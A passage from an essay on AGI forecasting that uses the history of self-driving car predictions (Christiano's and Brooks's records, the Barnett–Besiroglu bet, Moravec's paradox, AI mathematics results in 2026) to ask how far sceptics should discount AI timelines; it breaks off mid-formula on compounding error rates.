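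Now that robotaxis have arrived, a sceptic who counted the lack of any public driverless service as evidence against early AGI has to reverse that update. A sceptic who counted the lack of Level 5 cars can keep it, because there are still none. Each further year without Level 5 cars adds some evidence, but only that year's, because the estimate already accounts for the years before 2023.

A forecast can also be one-sided in its structure. The commenter who saw the first five steps as a single trend pointed out that the essay has five steps for events that could derail AGI and none for surprises that could put it back on track. Adding three such surprises, each with a 5% chance, raised the essay's estimate from 0.4% to 14.2%. With a 1% chance each, the estimate would still be about 3%. The commenter accepted that if AGI is decades away, a surprise is more likely to delay it past 2043 than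 to bring it forward to before then. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of surprise the forecaster includes.

### Sanders's list

To make the essay easier to check, Christiano also asked when a self-driving car would do as well as a tourist driving in a random American city, and how closely that forecast was connected to the one about AGI. Christiano put the chance of such a car within ten years at perhaps 80%. If Sanders also thought it fairly likely, it seemed odd to cite the car's absence in 2023 as evidence against AGI by 2043.

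Sanders thought there was a 75% chance that the tourist would still be the better driver in 2030. He then set out what different outcomes would mean for his forecast of AGI. This is unusually good practice because it commits him to an interpretation before he knows the result.

| By | What happens with self-driving | What it would mean for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Robotaxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Negative |
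| 2030 | Robotaxis are widespread in the US, but remain rare across the world, as do privately owned self-driving cars | Neutral |
| 2030 | Cars are superhuman on many measures of driving, beyond crash rates alone | Positive |
| 2030 | Cars can quickly learn new areas, signs and rules, and spread rapidly across all countries | Strongly positive |
| 2043 | Most cars and trucks are still not self-driving | Strongly negative |

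None of these dates has arrived, but as of December 2026 the outcome for 2030 looks likely to fall between negative and neutral. Rare situations are still a problem. Sanders's examples in 2023 included a firefighter waving a driver past a burning car, and Waymo's recall in November 2026 was partly about hand signals from police. Waymo's cars also still need remote help.

The neutral outcome requires robotaxis to be widespread in the United States, and service in a dozen or so cities probably doesn't qualify. Robotaxis could be widespread by the end of 2030. If ridership doubles every 11 to 20 months, Waymo would be giving between 2.5 million and 13 million rides a week by then. The upper figure is not far below Lyft's ridership in 2024. Robotaxis would be an ordinary service in many large cities, but people would still do most of the driving. This is close to what Sanders expected.

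The positive outcomes look less likely. Waymo's injury-crash rate is far below that of human drivers, but Sanders ruled out crash rates as sufficient on their own because a company can improve them by choosing slower or easier routes. That caveat applies to Waymo, whose cars currently stay off freeways. On learning new places quickly, Waymo now opens cities much faster than it did in its Phoenix years, but it is still far from expanding rapidly across all countries.

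Sanders's list gives the direction of each update but not its size, apart from the word "strong". A reader who wanted to use the list in Bayes' rule would have to supply the likelihoods, and would soon face the same question that divided the two forecasters in the worked example.

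## What do past forecasts of self-driving say about forecasts of AGI?

Most well-known forecasts of self-driving cars gave dates that were too early. This is a good reason to discount forecasts about machines that have to work in the physical world, but a much weaker reason to discount forecasts of what AI can do on a computer, because sceptics have often underestimated those abilities over the same years.

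### Choosing a reference class

Someone planning a kitchen renovation can estimate how long it will take from the builder's plan or from how long the neighbours' renovations took. Using the neighbours' renovations is a simple case of reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past cases, works out how often or how quickly they succeeded, and starts from that base rate. Past cases include the unforeseen delays that plans tend to leave out.

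Choosing a base rate is difficult because any case belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ widely. A forecast of AGI by 2033 could belong to at least three.

- **AI products that companies promised by a certain date.** Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, made by major executives up to 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 had fallen due and none had come true. A standard rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives a base rate of 1 in 20, or 5%.
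- **Safety-critical machines.** These usually go through years of supervised use before anyone trusts them alone. Google's project took 11 years to reach a driverless service open to the public.
- **Milestones for general AI models.** In a bet from 2022 that mixed such milestones with physical ones, the sceptics conceded years before the deadline.

The 5% is less precise than it looks. All 18 forecasts were about the same technology, so a single obstacle could have made all of them wrong, and they are closer to one independent case than to 18. They are also a biased sample, because people who think a technology is far off rarely publish a date for it.

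Professional forecasters have no formula for choosing a reference class. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who has an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, was asked whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since the list appeared, but Mayland rejected "one in 25 years" as the base rate because the problems were about a century old on average. When the interviewer suggested AI's scores on mathematics tests as a reference class, Mayland didn't know whether they were a useful one.

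### Christiano's bets

Christiano's record is unusually informative because he attached probabilities to his forecasts and bet on them. In April 2016 he put the chance of self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023 at 60%. He offered even odds to attract many bets and make his position clear, and he took about a dozen. His estimate was 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

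Looking back, Christiano thought 30–40% would have been right. In 2016 he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject and given too little weight to experts' sense of obstacles that are hard to put into words. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the date depended on things nobody could foresee, such as a pandemic that set back ride-hailing.

The outcome is only weak evidence about which estimate was better. A forecaster who gave self-driving cars a 60% chance of arriving by a given date gave a 40% chance to what happened, while one who said 10% gave it a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.44, which slightly favours the sceptic. Losing a dozen bets adds little evidence, because they were all about nearly the same event.

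The terms of the forecast are a little uncertain. In an online discussion in early 2023, Christiano described the 60% as requiring a service to cover half of the commutes within each city, but in July he wrote that it did not. He was wrong on either version, but the difference would have mattered if the outcome had been closer.

The experts Christiano consulted had been more sceptical than he was. The three who worked on self-driving cars said that even 50% seemed crazy. He attributes the common impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. But another participant in the 2023 discussion recalled that around 2015 it was common knowledge that truck drivers would lose their jobs within three to five years, and that a buyer of a new car in 2018 could reasonably worry that self-driving models would ruin its resale value.

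Written forecasts from the time fall somewhere in between. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 198 people gave a combined probability of 35% to fully autonomous cars by 2018 (Metaculus' *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*). The same crowd would presumably have given more than 50% to 2023, unless it had a much easier achievement in mind than ten cities. The general public gave later dates. In a survey of 18,970 people in 128 countries between 2014 and 2019, the median answer for when most cars would be able to drive fully automatically was 2030.

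Christiano says that people in the car industry tended to think 30% was too high for self-driving cars, whereas the AGI researchers he most respects tend to think his 30% for transformative AI is too low. If the lesson of self-driving cars is to trust the people who work on a technology, forecasters should be more confident in short AI timelines.

The weakness of this argument is that Christiano chose which researchers to count. FRI also runs LEAP, a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, defined to cover only non-physical work, would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20%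 chance of AGI by 2039, a much more cautious forecast than those of the researchers Christiano had in mind.

### Christiano's second forecast

In July 2023, a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast. Christiano gave a median of 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He also said he would take an even-odds bet on July 2028.

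Brooks recorded that Waymo was operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta at the start of 2026. Waymo also serves San José as part of the Bay Area, which makes six. So Waymo was operating in just over half of the cities when the median date passed.

Waymo then expanded quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities on 2 September, including Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which were just opening. The total is consistent with those three, the five cities from 2025, the five more that Waymo had promised for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and Nashville, which Lambert also lists. Excluding the three new cities and Orlando, which is not among the 50 largest US cities, leaves ten of those 50.

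Some of these services first admitted only people from a waiting list. Waymo admitted its first Dallas riders this way in February and opened the service to everyone on 4 August. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October. If a city counts only once anyone can download the app and ride, and San José counts separately, the tenth city probably qualified by then.

By either standard, the forecast was less than ten months early, and Christiano would already have won the bet on July 2028. He also gave a median of 3.5 years, or January 2027, for services that cover more than half of a city's commutes. That forecast is harder to score because operators don't publish the figure.

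One good result doesn't prove much skill. Christiano said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and he had changed both medians within a minute of posting them. Still, his two forecasts give a rough measure of the delay. In 2016 he thought self-driving cars would probably take about seven years to reach ten cities, and they took about ten years.

### Executives and analysts

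Musk's forecasts missed by much more. In April 2019 he predicted a million self-driving-ready Teslas on the road within a year, according to Brooks's essay from that May. In October 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by year's end. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks put at 30 cars. Musk also wanted the service to operate in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. Tesla had reached none of them by then, though it has since expanded in Texas and Florida.

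The most extreme forecast came from the think tank RethinkX, which predicted that self-driving cars would account for 95% of all car miles by 2030, according to Automotive Fleet. Going from one American mile in 10,000 to 95% by the end of 2030 would take about 13 doublings in four years, or one every 3.7 months. Waymo's ridership has recently taken 11 months or more to double.

Industry experts have been more careful, but their dates also tend to slip. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of people in the autonomous-vehicle business, the expected date moved from 2030 to 2032 for city pilots of self-driving private cars and from 2031 to 2032 for viable driverless trucking.

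These errors of ten months, three years and a factor of several thousand are too different to give a single correction for AI forecasts. Executives also have products to sell and investors to reassure, so their record on cars is most useful for judging an executive's promise of AGI by a certain date.

### How good is the sceptics' record?

Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. His main predictions about driverless taxis are listed below.

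| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A service with fixed stops in one major US city | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Services in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 cities |
| A service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | San Francisco has had something close to this since 2024 |
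| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | Brooks knows of no city that plans to, except perhaps Singapore |

Brooks's prediction is hard to grade for San Francisco. In January 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo had a service there that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he objected that remote staff help the cars and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. He also added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what companies promised but work differently. One reader complained online that Brooks had left himself enough leeway to classify Waymo as driver assistance and call his prediction right.

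The complaint has some force. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counted services with remote help towards the 50 cities, which was generous to his critics because it made the prediction easier to refute. But if remote help is acceptable in 50 cities, it should be acceptable in one, and by that standard the 2032 prediction was eight years too late.

The form of Brooks's predictions also makes his record look better than it is. A forecast of "not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens earlier, so it would still be correct if the fiftieth city arrived in 2090. A long run of successes shows that he seldom underestimates how fast things will happen, but not that he can predict when they will. He says he was a little too optimistic overall.

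Brooks's forecasts were most accurate about how far the taxis would spread and least accurate about what they would be able to do. He made a similar mistake in January 2026, when he wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". By November, people in Dallas could hail one, although a few cars in one city may not be what he meant by "realistic".

Brooks's predictions closest to AGI are still unresolved. He expects that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and that none before 2050 will understand people as well as a six-year-old does. These predictions are about what robots will be able to do, so his success in predicting how many cities would have driverless taxis gives them little support.

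Sanders, who is just as sceptical about AGI, has forecast self-driving more accurately. In 2018 he gave a 90% chance that self-driving cars would not be on sale by 2025, and a 90% chance that they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them. He also expected a slow rollout, city by city. These forecasts have all held up. They show that a sceptic about AGI can understand the car business well, but nearly all of them were about how a product would reach customers.

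### One panel on cars and mathematics

A fairer test is to ask the same people about both self-driving cars and general AI. In a 2016 survey, for example, AI researchers made forecasts about truck driving as well as language tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 and included calibration questions, which check how well people judge their own certainty. LEAP now provides a pair of forecasts that can be partly checked against events.

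FRI told its panel that Level 4 cars had provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%. He suspected that the experts were assuming self-driving cars would spread as fast as AI improves. In his view, AI's capabilities grow faster than companies can put them to use, because companies still have to deal with one city and one regulator after another.

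Waymo probably gave four or five times as many weekly rides in September 2026 as at the end of 2024. If the overall market has not grown, robotaxis now provide between 1% and 1.5% of trips. That share would have to at most slightly more than double to reach Mayland's figure, but grow five- to sevenfold to reach the experts' figure. The experts were probably much too optimistic about 2027.

Their forecast for 2030 is more plausible. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expected a 20% share by the end of that year, and the public 12%. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* forecasts 8%, with about 35,000 robotaxis on the road. If ridership doubles every 11 to 20 months, the share at the end of 2030 would be between 6% and 30%, a range that includes all three forecasts.

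The panel seems to have made the opposite mistake about mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. Mayland gave 40%. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The forecast can't formally resolve yet because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication. That wait could still end before the deadline.

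One proof is a small sample, and it isn't shocking when an event with a 20% chance happens. But moving every AI forecast later because self-driving cars arrived slowly would have made the panel's forecast about taxis more accurate and its forecast about mathematics less accurate.

### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, a forum post argued that there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Two sceptics, Barnett and Besiroglu, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version ending in 2030, at three to one in their favour. They found one taker for each version and risked $500 on each, to win $500 on the first and $1,500 on the second.

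Barnett later went through the list and explained what he thought he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% shows less than it seems | Met on average; less certain for every subject |
| A training run costing $1 billion, or using 10³⁰ operations | The existing trend would have reached this in time | Unclear |
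| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest APPS programming problems | Faulty programs could pass the tests | Reportedly met |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold is easier than he had believed | Met in 2025 |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at nearly human speed | Still thought the bet was right | Not met |
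| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good | Not met |

The sceptics' position weakened within months. The best published score on MATH had been 6.9%, and in June 2022 a Google model scored about 50%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about half. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) said he had moved substantially towards shorter timelines. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither waited for two milestones to be met, though MATH and the Olympiad were eventually enough to decide the bet.

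Neither physical milestone was met. Barnett had come to regret the Tesla item as much as most of the others, but his original pessimism about it was correct. Its terms were very strict, since the cars had to be able to drive between any two legal locations in the country, in all the weather people drive in. A reader suggested letting any company qualify, but that would not have changed the result, because Waymo's cars stay within their service areas.

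While defending the bet, Barnett wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent when there were still no good self-driving cars, no dishwashing robots and no AI that could handle mathematical word problems. This is close to Bouchard's intuition that easier problems should be solved first. But AI learned to handle the word problems while good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots were still missing. The original forum post had said this might happen, because an AI could be extremely good at software while its grasp of physical scenes hardly improved.

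The bet is limited as evidence because its result fits two explanations. Physical tasks may be slow to automate, or any task may be slow to automate when the machine has to work outside a test. Driving and dishwashing were the only physical tasks on the list, and they were also the only ones that required a machine to work dependably in ordinary conditions. The other milestones were test scores and a measure of spending.

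### How wide should the discount be?

Brooks's predictions about other technologies help separate these explanations. In 2018 he thought electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also expected space companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and they are not. Neither prediction depended on better AI. Products that need factories, permits and paying customers are often late, so some of the delay in self-driving cars probably has nothing to do with AI.

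Coding assistants are a digital product that improved quickly in everyday use. When Brooks first asked ChatGPT for help with a programming job, it made up library functions. By January 2026 he was reporting real progress in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. This is only one product, but people were using it for paid work, and its progress suggests that moving from testing to everyday use doesn't always take a decade.

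A small general discount still seems fair. Christiano's seven years turned into ten, and stretching a ten-year AI forecast by the same proportion would make it about 14 years. But he also says his other AI predictions since 2016 missed about equally often in both directions, so his record doesn't justify stretching all of them. A larger discount makes sense for forecasts that depend on physical products, and an even larger one for dates from someone selling those products.

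How much the record of self-driving cars affects an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include physical work in their definition, so the record applies directly to their forecast. It applies much less to forecasts of software that could replace human experts in desk work.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy fall between the two, because an economy needs both kinds of work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a disagreement between Barnett and Ege Erdil, both then at the research group Epoch AI, about when American economic growth will exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median is 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's is 2055 to 2060. Erdil's is later partly because AI has progressed slowly on routine and physical tasks, which he thinks are harder to automate than mathematics or programming.

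## Is driving easier than the work of an engineer or scientist?

Driving is easier than science for most people, but probably not for machines. By December 2026, AI had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, while no car could drive itself everywhere a person can drive. If driving were easier for machines, as the argument from self-driving cars assumes, we would expect the reverse, although proving theorems is only part of what scientists do.

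### Why driving looks easier

Most adults can learn to drive, and driving is one bounded task. The driver works a wheel and a couple of pedals, follows a rulebook and has an obvious goal: to arrive without hitting anything. A scientist has to choose a question worth asking, invent a way to answer it and notice when the answer is wrong. Long stretches of driving are also repetitive, and machines usually take over repetitive work first.

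Many AI researchers ranked the tasks in the same way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in the spring of 2016. As a group, they expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, but not to prove publishable theorems routinely until about 2059. Of the four jobs they were asked about, they expected their own to be automated last. The median forecast for when that would happen ranged from 80 years away among those who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America.

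*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. The ranking had changed little by then. The researchers expected that it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 19 before it could write a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 before it could prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 before it could solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem. When asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, more people named one in computing or mathematics than in any other field.

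### Moravec's paradox

Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared what different programs could do and reached the opposite ranking, that seeing and handling objects is harder for computers than reasoning. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. In 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

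Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. We don't notice how good we are because everybody else is just as good. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but before computers nothing else could compete with them.

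By his rough estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. "Easy" in this sense means that a machine needs little computing power to match a person, regardless of how much effort the person feels.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, has used the same idea to explain why most adults can learn to drive. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), he argues that we judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians are far better than ordinary ones, while abilities that evolved over a long time look easy because people differ much less in them. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies this idea, using variation in human performance as one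 indicator of how exposed a task is to automation.

Driving requires people to judge distances, track moving objects and guess what those objects will do next. People did not evolve to drive, but they can already do all this before their first lesson. If Erdil is right, the fact that most adults can drive shows how well equipped people are for it, but is weak evidence of how much a machine would need to do the same.

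Christiano drew the same conclusion in 2023. He argued that people evolved to be extremely good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could easily be at least as hard to automate as engineering or science. He said this was not an excuse made up after the cars were late, since the idea that science is hard and perception is easy had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

He is right that the idea is old. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that even if computers soon automated most work with information, people would still do the work of transport, construction, repair and cleaning. But the 2016 survey suggests that few machine-learning researchers applied this idea to their forecasts. They had presumably heard of the paradox, but they still predicted that truck driving would be automated three decades before mathematical research.

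### How far to trust the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox has no predictive power. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argues that it comes from a biased selection of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and researchers have no reason to study them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, and researchers make so little progress that they rarely discuss them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty will seem inversely related even if they are unrelated across all tasks.

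Narayanan also says that nobody had tested the paradox, but a small test has appeared since. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people and AI models on 100 puzzles of several kinds, including arithmetic and Minesweeper. It measures difficulty for people by how long they took to reach a correct answer, and for the models by how much text they generated while working towards a valid one.

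Within a family of puzzles, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Minesweeper was easier than average for people but harder than average for GPT and Claude.

This fits what has happened with cars. A snowy road at night is harder than an empty street for both people and computers, but that doesn't tell us whether driving is harder than algebra. The study can't settle the argument with Narayanan, though, because somebody still had to choose the puzzle families, and none of them involved physical movement.

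A more serious problem is that people who accept the paradox disagree about which tasks should be hard for AI. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines. Chatbots were conversing fluently within two years. Erdil, writing after that, counts language as a skill that evolved recently and that AI should therefore learn early. Because the explanation can be adjusted this easily, it deserves only modest confidence.

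Moravec counted common sense, along with perception, among the things that are hard for computers. He remarked that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Engineers and scientists need plenty of common sense, which makes it harder to argue from his text that they will be easy to replace. Moravec's paradox gives a reason to expect AI to do the formal parts of their work before it can drive, but not necessarily the whole job.

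### What AI did first

The forecasts in the two surveys can now be compared with events.

| Milestone | When researchers expected it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform truck drivers | 2027 (2016 survey) | Aurora began driverless freight runs on one Texas route in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing what to prove | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | AI has proved major theorems; choosing them routinely is less clear |
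| Solve a long-standing open problem without human help | 2050 (2023 survey) | Met, or very nearly, in autumn 2026 |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region (2016 survey) | Not met |

The clearest case of unaided work by AI is in theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

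The Riemann hypothesis fell in November, with AI's help. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether a certain kind of operator on an infinite-dimensional space must always map some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no. An internal model found the counterexample, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

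Progress in software has been similar. The evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models can complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude.

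AI can already do mathematics that only a few experts can do, though it can't yet drive everywhere. A machine therefore doesn't have to master driving before it can do expert intellectual work.

The comparison is a little unfair, however, because cars have to be more reliable. A model can fail at a proof many times and needs to find it only once, while a car has to cope with every road on every trip. If one impressive feat were enough, self-driving cars succeeded early, with the desert race of 2005 and Mahan's solo ride in 2015. An agent that completes half of its programming tasks can be very useful, but a taxi that completed only half of its journeys would quickly be taken out of service.

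A mathematician's job involves more than solving famous problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding (Terence Tao and colleagues, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Scientists and engineers also have to run experiments and deal with suppliers, colleagues and faulty equipment.

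In his essay, Narayanan offers a rival explanation for the order of events. He distinguishes closed domains, which have fixed rules and quick, accurate feedback, from open ones such as law or scientific research. Mathematics is about as closed as a domain can be, because software can check a proof line by line. Programming is fairly closed because a programmer can run tests, while driving on public roads is open.

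The two explanations lead to different forecasts for office work. If evolution explains the order, AI should be able to do most desk jobs before it can drive everywhere. If feedback explains it, a lawyer's or manager's job might take AI at least as long to master as driving. The success of chatbots slightly favours the evolutionary explanation, because conversation has no fixed rules either. But a chatbot can converse well without being fit to run a court case, and we can't tell from the mathematics results which explanation is right.

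Even so, the order should change the sceptic's calculation from the worked example. That sceptic gave only 13% weight to scenarios in which driving is about as hard as expert work, or in which cars and AGI arrive almost together. If the sceptic started from 50% instead because of the mathematics results, the absence of self-driving cars would lower a 30% estimate for early AGI to about 21%, rather than 12.5%.

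### Mitchell's warning

It would also be a mistake to treat an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AGI must be close. Mitchell calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. People tend to assume that an amazing result in a narrow area brings the whole field that much closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

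Mitchell's paper opens with the failed forecasts of self-driving cars by 2020, and sceptics can fairly cite it against anyone who extrapolates from theorem proving to AGI. But the paper also undermines the sceptics' own argument, which assumes that there is a single path to AGI with driving near the beginning. If success at one task is weak evidence of how far along the path we are, so is failure. The second fallacy Mitchell describes, the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", is very close to the sceptics' first premise.

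The warning is also somewhat weaker now than it was in 2021. Deep Blue, one of Mitchell's examples, could only play chess. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and the same model can work on a proof, repair a program and draft a letter. Success in several unrelated areas is better evidence of generality than success in one, though it is still not general intelligence.

### Does an AGI have to be able to drive?

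Suppose that AI can carry out research projects from start to finish by 2032, but no car can drive itself everywhere until 2040. On Brooks's definition, which includes driving, AGI arrives in 2040 at the earliest. For someone forecasting AI that automates research, the date is 2032, and self-driving cars matter only as evidence. The two could agree about every event between now and 2040 and still appear to disagree by eight years.

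Small changes in wording can have even larger effects. The 2023 survey asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but one of their suggestions is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks".

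There is a case for leaving driving out of a test of machine intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to calling human intelligence general, since evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world and we cannot echolocate as some animals can. If so, a test that requires every human skill measures how closely a machine resembles a human. The obvious reply is that roads, kitchens and building sites were designed for humans, so a machine that can't cope with them will leave a lot of work undone.

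Bouchard dismissed exemptions for robotics as special pleading, or exceptions made without a good independent reason. Brooks made a related complaint about companies that call a limited service a taxi, saying that words lose their value if people can "redefine words on a whim". If forecasters redefine AGI to exclude each task that AI fails at, their forecasts can never be wrong.

Moravec separated physical work from work with information long before anyone had missed a deadline for robotaxis, and his reason had nothing to do with cars, so the distinction was not invented to explain the delays. Erdil's December 2024 ranking put mathematics, research and software ahead of jobs such as plumbing and surgery, and it has mostly proved correct so far. He already had some evidence for it, because AI was improving quickly at mathematics by then.

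The charge is stronger against forecasters who change definitions partway through an argument. Someone who leaves physical work out of the definition of AGI to get an early date can't then claim that AGI will replace plumbers and truck drivers as soon as it arrives. They would need a second argument, perhaps that AI researchers would quickly solve robotics.

The limits of robot bodies don't explain the slow arrival of self-driving cars well. Lack of dexterity may explain why no robot can reliably wash the dishes, but a car needs no hands, and computers have been able to work the steering and brakes for decades. When Waymo's cars still fail, it is often because they misinterpret something, such as a police officer's gesture or an ambiguous row of cones. Anyone who argues that driving is a special case therefore has to point to the difficulty of perceiving and understanding unfamiliar scenes.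 Some of that difficulty is specific to roads, but some of it could also affect an AI system doing office work.

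## Will other uses of AI need the reliability that driving needs?

Some will, mainly where a mistake can do serious harm before anyone can correct it. Much desk work needs less reliability, because somebody can check a contract or a program before relying on it. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, can therefore be useful there even if they often fail.

### The march of nines

In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that later became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought driverless cars were very close. Waymo took six more years to open a driverless service to the public, and in October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near done.

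He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, each further nine takes about the same amount of work as the last, so an impressive demonstration may be only the first of many equal stages. During his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines (he wasn't sure which), which works out to one every 20 to 30 months.

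This is an engineer's rule of thumb, and Karpathy didn't say what the percentages count. The number of nines depends heavily on that. Waymo's cars in California drive about 206 miles between requests for remote help, so they complete roughly 99.5% of miles without a request, which is two nines. But they have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so they complete more than 99.9999% of miles without an injury crash, which is six nines.

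Avoiding disaster and finishing the job unaided are separate kinds of reliability. A self-driving car can be better at the first than the second because it usually detects when it can't interpret a scene, then stops and asks for help. An office agent that knew when to stop and ask would also need a lower rate of unaided success to be useful.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent of each other, then

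chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ

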